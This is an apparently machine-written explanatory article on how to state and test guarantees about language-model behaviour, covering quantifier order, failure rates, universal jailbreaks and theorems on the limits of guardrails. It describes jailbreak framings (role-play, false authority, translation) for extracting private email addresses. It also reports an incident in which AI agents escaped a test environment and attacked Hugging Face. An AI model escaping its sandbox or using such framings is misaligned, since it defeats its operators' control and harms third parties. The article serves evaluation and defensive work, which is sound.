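# Stating and verifying guarantees about AI behaviour across many prompts and contexts

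## What a guarantee over many prompts consists of

A guarantee about an AI system is a claim about how the system behaves over a stated class of inputs, together with the evidence for that claim. Companies that deploy language models, and the customers and regulators who depend on them, usually want the claim to cover every request of a certain kind, but they usually have only a record of tests. Even if testers choose 500 prompts carefully and the assistant passes them all, it does not follow that the assistant will behave acceptably on every prompt of that kind, including prompts that nobody has written yet.

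Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, found this gap in two commercial models. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 against the safety claims in each model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and expected behaviour. On 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark, Claude refused 94 and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers then produced 1,836 variants by substituting words, adding or deleting modifiers, paraphrasing, or changing the social group that a request concerned. They confirmed 19 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with a variant. Together, these cases contradicted six of the nine published claims that the test could check. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request for slurs against one ethnic group but supplied slurs against another in all five runs.

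### The claim and its five parts

Consider a help-desk assistant: a language model that a company puts behind its support page. It answers customers' questions, it can look up orders and accounts, and it must not reveal private email addresses. Before launch, testers write 500 prompts that try to get an address out of it, and all 500 responses are clean. The guarantee the company would like to give is wider than that:

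*For all requests r and contexts c in the input class, the response passes the behaviour test.*

In symbols:

$$\forall (r,c) \in X:\quad T\big(r,c,S(r,c)\big)=\text{pass}$$

The request *r* is what the customer types. The context *c* is everything else that can affect the response: the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), the conversation so far, the language, the tools and the retrieved documents. The input class *X* is the set of request and context combinations that the claim covers. *S*(*r*, *c*) is the system's response, and *T* is the behaviour test for whether that response is acceptable. Context is a separate variable because the same request can be harmless in one context and risky in another. For example, "Who placed order 4471?" can lead the assistant to leak the buyer's address if the retrieved record includes it, but can't expose anything if the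 record holds only a product code.

A complete guarantee over many prompts has five parts: a fixed system, an input class, a behaviour test, quantifiers and a tolerated failure rate. Changing any of these makes it a different claim, which the old evidence may not support.

The guarantee has to cover one particular system, with its model version, settings and surrounding software all fixed. Moshood and colleagues, for example, name a dated snapshot of GPT-5.5 and its reasoning level. If the help-desk company moves to a newer model or rewrites the code that assembles its prompts, the 500 clean responses describe only the old assistant. Naming the model alone would not be enough. In tests of 12 agents on *AgentCIScope* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in applications such as Gmail and Slack, leakage depended on both the model and the software that runs it.

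The input class can be narrow (English questions about orders, in a fresh conversation, under the company's own system prompt) or wide (any text in any language, with any documents in the context). A leak in response to a Portuguese request refutes the wide claim but not the narrow one. The system prompt is an especially important part of the input class because it is easy to change and can have a large effect. On *PrivacyBench* (2025), which tests personalised assistants in multi-turn conversations, adding a simple privacy-aware system prompt cut the average leakage rate to 5.12%. A result with such an instruction is no evidence about the same assistant without it.

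It can also be hard to judge whether a prompt belongs to the class. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, automated judges flagged 312 apparent failures. People who read them found that in 159 cases the rewording had changed the intent of the request. Those prompts were no longer harmful requests, so a model that answered them did not violate the guarantee.

A guarantee also needs a behaviour test, which may be a rule, a program, a judge model or a person. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can write down exactly when a picture shows a dog. Other properties can be stated exactly, such as the requirement that small changes to an image leave its classification unchanged. For the help desk, "gives a good answer" is hard to define, while "reveals no private email address" is much easier but still leaves decisions to make. The European Commission counts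 an address of the form name.surname@company.com as personal data, but not one like info@company.com. A test that fails every response containing an "@" would therefore wrongly fail a response that gives the help desk's own address, and it would miss a private address spelled out in words. Someone must also decide whether the assistant may read a customer's own address back to them.

A test can also check the wrong thing. In April 2026 the Singapore food company Bee Cheng Hiang exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses to other customers, through mailing code that an employee had written with an AI tool. According to The Straits Times' *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*, the employee tested the code only by checking activity logs, and nobody reviewed the content of the test email, where the addresses were visible.

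A test can target the right behaviour and still misclassify responses. For 135 of the 312 flagged cases, Moshood and colleagues asked human readers a second question, whether the model had really complied, and the readers said yes for only 19. Relying on the automated judges alone would have given a failure count sixteen times as high for the same two models.

A quantifier specifies how many members of a class a claim covers. If the help-desk guarantee used "there exists" instead of "for all", it would mean only that the assistant leaks nothing on at least one input, which a single test with the input "hello" could establish.

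The last part, the tolerated failure rate, is necessary because a language model can answer the same request differently on different occasions. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace the main internal cause to the way a model generates text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software may then pick one at random according to those probabilities. One different token early on can lead to a different tool call and from there to a different outcome. In their example of a customer-support agent, the same message might lead to a clarifying question on one run, an account lookup on another and a referral to a human on a third. *S*(*r*, *c*) is therefore better understood as a probability distribution over responses *y*, and the claim becomes:

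$$\forall (r,c) \in X:\quad \Pr_{y \sim S(r,c)}\big[T(r,c,y)=\text{fail}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The strict claim sets ε to zero, so no input has any chance of producing a leak. If ε is one in a thousand, each input may produce a leak in at most one of every thousand responses on average. A weaker claim applies the same limit to the average over a prompt distribution, which gives each input a probability of turning up. An assistant can satisfy the weaker claim even if one prompt in a thousand leaks an address every time, and anyone who finds such a prompt can use it at will.

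A failure rate quoted without the other parts has no definite meaning. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate always depends jointly on the model, the procedure for drawing out harmful responses, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. A stricter judge, for example, raises the rate even when the model stays the same. The rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023, reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful ones. As Kaur notes, users receive responses, but readers cannot work out the rate per response from the card. Repeated runs can also change the verdict, as on *AgentCIScope*,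 where running the same agents again exposed failures that a single run had missed.

### "For all" and "there exists"

Logicians write "for all" as ∀ and "there exists" as ∃. A universal claim uses the first and holds only if every member of the class has the property in question. An existential claim uses the second and holds if at least one member does. Susanszky's *Dealing with multiple quantifiers*, a chapter of an open logic textbook, has an example small enough to check by hand. There are three people. Jackie loves Kim, Kim loves Jackie, Tamia loves Jackie, and there is no other love among them, self-love included. "Someone loves Kim" is true, and pointing to Jackie proves it. "Everyone loves Jackie" is false, because Jackie does not. (When a sentence contains both quantifiers their order matters: here everyone loves someone, yet there is no one who loves everyone.)

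To deny that everyone loves Jackie is to assert that there exists someone who does not love Jackie. To deny that anyone loves Tamia is to assert that all three people fail to love Tamia. Negation always turns one quantifier into the other in this way:

$$\neg\,\forall x\,P(x)\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\exists x\,\neg P(x) \qquad\qquad \neg\,\exists x\,P(x)\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\forall x\,\neg P(x)$$

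Bollig defines "for all" as an abbreviation for "there does not exist an exception", then writes fairness, robustness and the equivalence of two networks as formulas that begin with "for all".

The help desk's strict guarantee is false exactly when the assistant can reveal a private address for at least one combination of request and context. Any such input is a counterexample, and it refutes the universal claim despite the 500 clean responses. It is also a witness, a single case that proves an existential claim, here that somebody can make the assistant leak. If the guarantee allows a failure rate ε above zero, one leaked address is not enough to refute it. A counterexample is then an input on which the assistant leaks at a rate above ε, and showing this usually takes repeated runs. Claims that mix universal and existential quantifiers are harder to settle, because in general no single input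 proves or refutes them.

Defenders and attackers have unequal tasks. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) bases its analysis on this difference, using two classes of statement from logic. A defender needs a Π₁ statement, which opens with an unbounded "for all", to say that no input and no length of run produces a violation. An attacker needs only a Σ₁ statement, which opens with an unbounded "there exists", so one working exploit is enough. The paper's case study is a July 2026 incident in which agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model left an isolated test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out by chaining previously unknown vulnerabilities in its package registry, the one component with limited internet access.

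The same asymmetry applies to a model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, observed that testing can prove that a model has a capability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model lacks it. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt.

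A clean record gives the defender correspondingly modest assurance. Kang and Kim quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence. They explain that a run of failed attacks looks the same whether no exploit exists or the search has not reached it yet. Moshood and colleagues follow this principle by reporting "no counterexample observed" for the three published claims that survived their variants, and they decline to call those claims verified.

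### Why nobody can test every prompt

Dijkstra's remark does not apply when testers check every case. Checking all three people in a group, for example, proves a universal claim about them. Every real model accepts inputs of limited length, so its possible inputs are finite and testers could in principle check them all, but there are too many to do so in practice.

Hydari and Iqbal give the rule for counting token strings: with *K* tokens in the vocabulary there are *K*^*L* strings of length *L*. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 and requests of exactly 20 tokens, about one sentence of English:

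$$100{,}000^{20} = (10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

A machine that had tested a billion strings a second since the universe began, about 13.8 billion years ago, would by now have tested about 4 × 10²⁶. Most strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁶⁰ were a request that a customer might type, there would still be 10⁴⁰ requests, and the same machine would need more than ten trillion times the age of the universe to test them.

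The assumptions behind this count are low. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,000, but *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) lists about 200,000 for GPT-5 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 4, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies the number of 20-token strings by about a million. Real requests are also longer than one sentence. The count leaves out context, although a single retrieved document of 500 tokens has 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. Testing a random system would also require running each input repeatedly. Kang and Kim conclude, for computers in general, that a finite space nobody can exhaust leaves a defender no better off than an infinite one, because untested cases always remain.

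### Four kinds of evidence

No one can list every input and response, so evidence for a guarantee has to cover untested inputs or unseen responses in some other way. Four methods are in use. With a sample, testers draw inputs from a stated prompt distribution, run the system on them, and estimate how often it fails across that distribution. A bound on the response distribution limits the total probability of unacceptable responses to a given input, including responses no one has seen the model produce. A proof derives the property from the system's weights and code, so it covers every input in the class without running each one. In an adversarial search, people or programs look for a counterexample, often using the result of each attempt to choose the next.

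## How the order of "for all" and "there exists" changes a claim

A mixed claim contains both a "for all" and a "there exists", and swapping the two usually changes its meaning. "Every prohibited request has some wording that gets it past the assistant" is bad for the company that runs the help desk. "Some wording gets every prohibited request past the assistant" is worse, because an attacker needs to learn only that one wording. Testers who report only a failure rate may be unable to tell which claim describes their assistant.

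### Two test results with the same failure rate

Suppose testers try to get private email addresses out of the help-desk assistant. They have three prohibited requests: for the address of whoever placed order 4471, for an employee's personal address, and for the addresses of everyone who returned a kettle. They try each request in three framings. In the role-play framing, the tester asks the assistant to act as a database that prints its records. In the authority framing, the tester claims to work in the company's IT department. In the translation framing, the tester writes in Portuguese. For simplicity, assume that the assistant always responds to the same input in the same way.

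In table A each framing works on one request, so the leaks lie on the diagonal:

| Table A | Order 4471 | Employee | Kettle returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | leaks | safe | safe |
| Authority | safe | leaks | safe |
| Translation | safe | safe | leaks |

In table B one framing works on all three requests and the others never work:

| Table B | Order 4471 | Employee | Kettle returns |
|---|---|---|---|
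| Role-play | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| Authority | safe | safe | safe |
| Translation | safe | safe | safe |

Both tables contain 3 leaks in 9 attempts, a failure rate of 33% if every cell counts equally. In both, every request has a framing that breaks it. Only in table B does a single framing break every request. With *L*(*f*, *r*) for "framing *f* makes the assistant leak on request *r*", the relation between the two claims is:

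$$\exists f\,\forall r\;L(f,r)\;\Longrightarrow\;\forall r\,\exists f\;L(f,r)$$

If one framing, such as role-play, works on every request, then every request has at least one framing that works on it. The converse is false. In table A, every request has a framing that works, but no framing works on all of them, because role-play fails on the employee's address, authority fails on the kettle returns, and translation fails on order 4471.

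The two results call for different repairs. Training the assistant to resist role-play removes every leak in table B but only one of the three in table A. Assistant A also takes more work to attack, because someone who doesn't know which framing suits a request may need to try all three. That takes little effort with three framings but a lot with many, and Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counted more than 100 million distinct attacks that they could assemble from 67 basic jailbreak techniques. To separate the two cases, testers can report the highest success rate of any single framing, which is 33% in table A and 100% in table B.

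A universal jailbreak is an attack of the table B kind. The strict form of the claim that one exists is ∃*f* ∀*r* *L*(*f*, *r*), with *r* ranging over the prohibited requests in a domain. Testers usually relax the "for all", since otherwise a single stubborn request would disqualify an attack that works on hundreds of others. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain of misuse:

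$$\exists f\,\exists D:\quad \text{share of requests } r \text{ in } D \text{ with } L(f,r) \;>\; 0.75$$

The attack still comes first, so it has to stay the same for every request. Timm and colleagues therefore fix every parameter of an attack before scoring it, and they exclude methods that adjust the prompt in response to the model's answers. Without such a rule the distinction would disappear, because if "try role-play, then authority, then translation" counted as one attack, it would break every request in table A too.

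To rule out a universal jailbreak, a company has to show that every framing fails on at least one request or, in the relaxed version, on at least a quarter of the requests in each domain. Assistant A passes that test even though some framing succeeds on each of its three requests. Timm and colleagues reported no universal jailbreaks for two of the four flagship models they tested, but that finding is compatible with a successful attack on every request.

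The order also affects what counts as proof. One leak proves that somebody can break the assistant, but to prove that a universal jailbreak exists, someone has to name a framing, such as role-play, and check it against every request. Kang and Kim mark this difference by counting blocks, where consecutive quantifiers of the same kind form one block. "There exist an input and a number of steps that produce a violation" has one block, and "there exists a framing that works for every request" has two.

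### Whether one choice may depend on the other

When "for every request" comes first, the framing may depend on the request. The claim is then equivalent to saying that some function maps each request to a framing that breaks it. For table A, the function maps order 4471 to role-play, the employee to authority and the kettle returns to translation. Logicians call this a Skolem function, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009). When "there exists" comes first, the Skolem function must be constant, giving every request the same framing. Such a function exists for table B but not for table A.

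Mathematicians encountered the distinction in the nineteenth century, when Karl Weierstrass defined the basic notions of calculus by stating which quantities may depend on which. A function is continuous if, for every point *a* and every tolerance ε, there exists a distance δ such that moving less than δ away from *a* changes the function's value by less than ε. It is uniformly continuous if δ depends only on ε, so that the same δ works at every point. The function *x*² is continuous but not uniformly continuous. To keep its value within 1 of *a*², *x* can increase by about 0.41 when *a* is 1, but only by about 0.005 when *a* is 100. The permitted distance shrinks towards zero as *a* grows, so no single δ works at every point.

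The same difference can be described as a game between two players, whom logicians call Abelard and Eloise. Abelard chooses the value for each "for all", Eloise chooses the value for each "there exists", and they move in the order in which the quantifiers appear. Eloise wins if the resulting statement is true. The whole claim is true exactly when she has a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing that wins whatever Abelard does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* records that in an 1898 lecture the philosopher C. S. Peirce explained "every" and "some" by who chooses the object.

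The player who moves later has the advantage. In "for every request there exists a framing", Abelard picks a request first, and Eloise then picks a framing that makes the assistant fail on it. Against assistant A, she can always do this and win. If she has to choose her framing first, Abelard can pick a request for which that framing doesn't work.

In an even smaller game, Abelard and Eloise each pick 0 or 1, and Eloise wins if the numbers match. If Abelard picks first and Eloise sees his choice, she can always win by copying it. If she has to announce her choice first, he can always win by picking the other number. If neither sees the other's choice, neither has a winning strategy, because whichever number one player picks, the other may happen to pick the number that beats it.

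### Why an operator needs one system prompt for every message

The company that runs the help desk writes its system prompt before any customer types a message. In the game, it moves first. These two claims are therefore of very different value to it:

$$\exists s\,\forall m\;\text{Safe}(s,m) \qquad\qquad \forall m\,\exists s\;\text{Safe}(s,m)$$

If some system prompt *s* keeps every message *m* safe, and the company knows which one, it can install that prompt and leave it in place. If the company knows only that each message has some system prompt that would make it safe, it would have to read each message before picking a prompt.

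The second claim can be true when the first is false. Suppose the behaviour test requires the assistant to refuse harmful messages and answer harmless ones, and the company has only two system prompts, "refuse the next message" and "answer the next message". Every message has a prompt that produces the right response, but neither prompt is right for every message. As in the game with 0 and 1, the company is in Eloise's position when she has to choose first. The function from messages to prompts has to do the hard part of the problem, which is telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

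If the company keeps the system prompt secret, attackers also have to choose without seeing the other side's choice, which can make successful attacks rarer. But secrecy can't make the first claim true, because "every message" includes the ones an attacker could find by luck.

Some claims fall between the two. A company that serves customers in five languages can write a separate system prompt for each language, but not for each message. It then needs the claim that for every language there exists a system prompt that is safe for every message in that language.

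Another option is to build the function. In *Sysformer*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to rewrite the system prompt to suit each user message, without changing the language model. The rewritten prompt is a list of numerical vectors rather than readable text. They trained the network on labelled messages to make the model refuse harmful ones and answer safe ones, and tested it with five models of at most 8 billion parameters. In the best cases, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 80% and compliance with safe prompts by 90%.

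An operator can use such a network because it is a single object that can be installed in advance. The guarantee the operator would want still has "there exists" in front:

$$\exists h\,\forall m\;\text{Safe}\big(h(m),m\big)$$

Here *h* is the network, and *h*(*m*) is the system prompt it produces for message *m*. The operator fixes *h* first, and the attacker then looks for a message on which it fails. Sharma and colleagues assume that there is an adaptive prompt that prevents harmful responses to any user prompt. Their experiments tested one trained network on held-out portions of two benchmarks, which contain 100 and 313 harmful prompts in total, so the results can't establish that the network works for every message.

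### How English hides the order

"Every request can be blocked by a filter" can mean that each request has a filter that blocks it, possibly a different one each time. It can also mean that a single filter blocks every request. The first reading is true of any assistant, since for any request someone could write a filter that blocks exactly that string of characters. A customer who understands the sentence in the second way will expect a much stronger guarantee.

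Linguists call this a scope ambiguity. Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with "Every farmer owns a donkey". On the surface-scope reading, the quantifiers apply in the order of the words, and each farmer has their own donkey. On the inverse-scope reading, all the farmers own the same donkey. People usually use what they know about the world to settle on one reading, without noticing the other. They assume there were many Big Macs if they read that every conference attendee ate a Big Mac, but only one event if they read that every conference attendee went to a networking event.

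Kamath and colleagues measured these preferences on sentences from law-school admission puzzles, dropping every sentence on which fewer than 75% of readers agreed. Readers preferred the surface reading for 112 of the remaining 153 sentences and the inverse reading for 41, so following word order would have given the less preferred reading for more than a quarter of them. A new group of readers chose the majority's reading only 90% of the time, even though the researchers had selected the sentences for agreement. Preferences also differ between languages, according to *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025), so readers of a translated safety policy may understand a different claim from readers of the original.

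For safety claims, world knowledge gives less help than it does with Big Macs. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, discuss the sentence "Every agent can prevent a breach". With *A* for "is an agent", *B* for "is a breach" and *P*(*x*, *y*) for "*x* can prevent *y*", its two readings are:

$$\forall x\,\big(A(x)\to\exists y\,(B(y)\wedge P(x,y))\big)$$

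$$\exists y\,\big(B(y)\wedge\forall x\,(A(x)\to P(x,y))\big)$$

In the first reading, each agent can prevent at least one breach, possibly a different one for each agent, while in the second there is one particular breach that every agent can prevent. Neither reading means that the agents together can prevent every breach, though a hurried reader probably takes the sentence that way. The researchers were building a dataset of 1,100 plain-language requirements, paired with translations into logic, for software that checks whether a system meets them. When a requirement allowed both readings, they recorded both formulas, because the software can return a different verdict for each.

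The word "can" contains another pair of quantifiers. In the logic that Aruta and colleagues use, a group of agents can ensure an outcome if there exists a strategy for the group such that, for all the ways the others may act, the outcome follows. Because "there exists" comes first, the same strategy must work whatever the others do, so a group that could succeed only by knowing its opponents' actions in advance doesn't meet the definition.

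Three ordinary safety sentences come apart in the same way:

| Sentence | "For all" first | "There exists" first |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer checks every high-risk response. | Each high-risk response has a reviewer who checks it, perhaps a different one each time. | One reviewer checks all the high-risk responses. |
| Every model passed a safety test. | Each model passed some test, perhaps its own. | There is one test that all the models passed. |
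| Some attack works on every model. | Each model has an attack that works on it. | One attack works on all the models. |

Most people would give the first sentence its weaker reading, although "a reviewer" comes before "every". A buyer who wants to compare models needs the stronger reading of the second sentence, since results on different tests may not be comparable. Only the stronger reading of the third sentence implies a weakness that all the models share. Writers can remove the ambiguity by adding words such as "the same test" or "a test of its own".

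Negation creates a similar ambiguity. "The filter didn't stop all of the attacks" can mean that some attacks got through or that all of them did. Order also matters in statistical claims, since "with 95% confidence" can come before or after "for every context".

### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

The headline *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (Help Net Security, 2026) could mean that one prompt breaks every set of guardrails, or that for each set there is some prompt that breaks it. The article makes the second claim, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI to disregard them. It reports on work by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026.

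Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to apply, leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev models guardrails as a checker *C*. It receives a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, and returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that every checker misses some truth connected with the prompts that a policy forbids:

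$$\forall C\;\exists T\;\forall p:\quad C(T,p)\neq 1$$

Vassilev considers an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power, and defines the forbidden set as the prompts that the operator's policy deems unacceptable and blocks. Vassilev first argues that this set is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest prompt, and an attacker could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of that prompt and tell the system to ignore the sentence. The result would be a longer prompt that is just as harmful, which Vassilev assumes the policy also forbids.

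The rest of the argument follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem. It uses a large number *n* and, for each forbidden prompt *x*, the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

A program can go through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stop when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, and output that *x*. Its text is fixed except for the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write, so for large *n* the program is shorter than *n* bits. If it output a prompt *x*, the statement that the checker had just accepted would be false, because a program shorter than *n* bits would have output *x*. So the checker never accepts such a proof, although infinitely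 many of the statements are true.

The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of computer programs. The argument doesn't depend on whether *x* is harmful or whether the guardrails let it through, and *x* is by definition a prompt that the policy blocks. Vassilev nevertheless concludes that some adversarial prompts evade any policy and make the system output undesirable information. The proof contains no step from "the checker can't verify this statement about *x*" to "the system answers *x*".

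The theorem can apply even when no prompt gets past the guardrails. Suppose the help-desk company replaces its assistant with a program that responds to every message with the same apology. The forbidden set now contains every possible prompt, so it is infinite and the theorem applies. The checker still can't prove certain facts about program lengths, but no prompt will ever extract an email address. This system is useless, but it shows that "there exists a set of guardrails that blocks every prompt" is true, which is the negation of "every set of guardrails has a prompt that gets past it".

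A result about the limits of guardrails has to require that they let harmless requests through, because a guardrail that blocks everything also blocks every dangerous request. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains such a result for guardrails that inspect the programs an AI agent wants to run. A perfect guardrail would block every dangerous program and no others, so it would have to decide which programs are dangerous. When danger depends on what a program does, no algorithm can decide that for all programs. The paper also proves that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many and every list leaves some out.

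Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length, but the size of the checker causes a problem. The search program has to contain the checker, so the argument works only if *n* is larger than the checker. At Vassilev's figure of four characters per token, a prompt of a million tokens is about 32 million bits, and a program that prints it is barely longer. A guard model with a billion parameters of 8 bits each is 8 billion bits. With *n* that large, every prompt that fits in the window has a program shorter than *n*, so the statement about *x* is false for all of them. Vassilev treats this case as satisfying the theorem because a checker can't prove a false statement, but the theorem is about a true statement that the checker fails to prove.

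Even if the conclusion about guardrails did follow, it would not provide one prompt that defeats them all, because "for all guardrails" comes before "there exists a prompt", so the prompt may depend on the guardrails. No single prompt could defeat every set of guardrails, because a defender can add a rule that blocks any given prompt. Vassilev relies on the same fact when recommending that defenders search for new adversarial prompts and keep updating their rules, since a prompt that beats the old rules may fail against the new ones. NIST adds that the proof does not show attackers how to find such prompts, and advises organisations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The advice is sensible because people keep finding attacks, not because of the theorem.

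### An earlier theorem about prompting out bad behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) does connect its mathematics to what a model outputs, but it needs stronger assumptions. It treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. Every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as agreeableness.

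The theorem has three conditions. The weight α must be above zero, however small. The average score of the ill-behaved source must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before. The two sources must also be distinguishable, meaning that in text drawn from the ill-behaved source, the logarithm of the ratio between each further sentence's probability under that source and its probability under the other must on average exceed a fixed amount β.

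Under these conditions, for every ε above zero there exists a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The prompt consists of sentences drawn from the ill-behaved source. Each one makes it more probable that the model will continue the text as that source would. The odds of this start near α and grow by a factor of about *e*^β per sentence. If α is two in a billion and β is 10, the odds are about even after two sentences and 22,000 to 1 after three. For Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. For those values, with ε at 0.1, the formula gives prompts of two to seven sentences.

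They also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved source from a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and drew prompts from that. The original model became disagreeable after about three sentences, as they had estimated. This supports the account for one model and a few behaviours, but it doesn't show that language models in general divide into a well-behaved source and an ill-behaved one.

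The system that refuses everything has no ill-behaved source, so α is zero, the theorem doesn't apply, and the system is not a counterexample. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a training method that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to prompts that bring it back. People often shorten the theorem to "any behaviour with non-zero probability can be prompted out", which leaves out the other two conditions. The order of the quantifiers also matters. The prompt comes from a particular model's ill-behaved source for a particular behaviour, so the theorem doesn't supply a universal jailbreak.

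A second theorem in the paper bears directly on the operator who has to write a system prompt first. Under some further conditions, if an aligning prompt of |*s*₀| sentences comes before the conversation, a misaligning message still exists, and the length that suffices grows by:

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,|s_0|+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}}+1$$

Here β′ is an upper limit on the average shift per sentence, σ measures how much the shift varies, and δ is the chance that the result fails for an aligning prompt drawn at random from the well-behaved source. With the values the researchers measured for agreeableness (β′/β = 1.5 and σ/β = 0.35) and δ at 0.1, a ten-sentence system prompt adds about 20 sentences to the attack. Because of δ, the theorem covers most such system prompts but not all, so it doesn't strictly rule out one that keeps every message safe.

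Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory guard against attacks, since a longer system prompt takes a longer attack to overcome. But their formula gives a length that is enough for an attack to work, so shorter attacks may also work. In their experiment, adding an aligning prompt delayed the bad behaviour by only about one sentence.

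## Defining the inputs and the behaviour that a guarantee covers

Before the help-desk company can make a guarantee about "every request for a private email address", it has to decide which requests belong to that class. It could write a list of them, fill in a template, collect paraphrases or write a program that generates them. Each method produces a different claim and leaves some requests out. The company also has to define the behaviour it is testing for, because a careless definition can make a guarantee worthless even if it is true.

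### Lists, templates, paraphrases and programs

A fixed list of prompts is the most exact definition, because testers can run every prompt on it. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, when OpenAI finds a new kind of failure, it often builds a fixed set of test tasks and runs them on later models to see whether the failure has come back. A list suits that purpose, but a claim about it covers no other prompts. Public prompts can also end up in a model's training data, and the model's responses to them may then reveal little about its responses to new ones.

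A template is a sentence with slots, such as "I'm {name} from {department} and I need the address of whoever placed order {number}". With 100 names, 20 departments and 5,000 order numbers, this template produces ten million prompts. They all share one sentence structure, so the class leaves out the same request worded differently. If half of the order numbers don't exist, half of the prompts can't reveal a buyer's address, and including them makes the assistant's record look better than it is.

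A family of paraphrases contains every prompt that means the same as a given one. This is closer to what the company wants to cover, but people can disagree about which prompts belong. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, made membership easier to judge by allowing only small edits. They tested models that answer questions about photographs, using software to add typing errors, stray spaces and odd capitals to the questions without touching negations, quantities or digits. Two people read 300 of the edited questions and judged that all had kept their meaning. The freer rewording that Moshood and colleagues used sometimes changed the intent of a request. Allowing only small edits makes membership clear, but it excludes most of the ways in which customers rephrase a question.

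When a program generates the prompts, the class is exactly the prompts it can output. The program also gives each prompt a probability, which defines a prompt distribution. The failure rate depends on this distribution.

### How Lumos builds a certificate

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing such programs. One of its examples tests whether a model stays safe through a three-turn conversation.

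The tester first supplies a graph whose nodes are questions meant to draw out dangerous information and whose edges join questions with closely related meanings. The program picks a node at random, then one of its neighbours, then a neighbour of that one, without repeating a question. These three nodes form a random subgraph. The program sends the model the three questions in order, each preceded by the earlier questions and responses. A judge assesses each response, and the conversation passes only if all three are safe.

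The program repeats this procedure many times, always from the same starting state, so that the draws are independent and follow the same distribution. A standard formula then converts the number of passes into the certificate, an interval that contains the true pass rate with a stated confidence, such as 95%. A judge model that remembers earlier conversations can break independence, because one verdict can influence the next, so Chaudhary and colleagues require a fresh session for every run.

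In another version, the program chooses each question based on the last response. It moves to a question less similar to the attacker's goal after a refusal, and to a more similar one after an answer. Nobody could list these conversations in advance, because they depend on the model under test. The language can also express relational claims. To test for gender bias, one program puts the same random instructions before two prompts that are identical except that one says "male engineer" and the other says "female engineer", and a judge compares the two responses.

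For a test of driving, the programs generated simulated street scenes and asked two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, a question about each picture. With 200 scenes for each combination of question and weather, they obtained these 95% intervals for the share of correct answers:

| Question | Correct answer | LLaVA, clear | LLaVA, rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
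| Is a right turn possible? | Always yes | 89–96% | 50–62% | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Yes if a barrier is ahead | 19–30% | 58–71% | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Always no | 58–73% | 48–63% | 76–88% | 81–91% |

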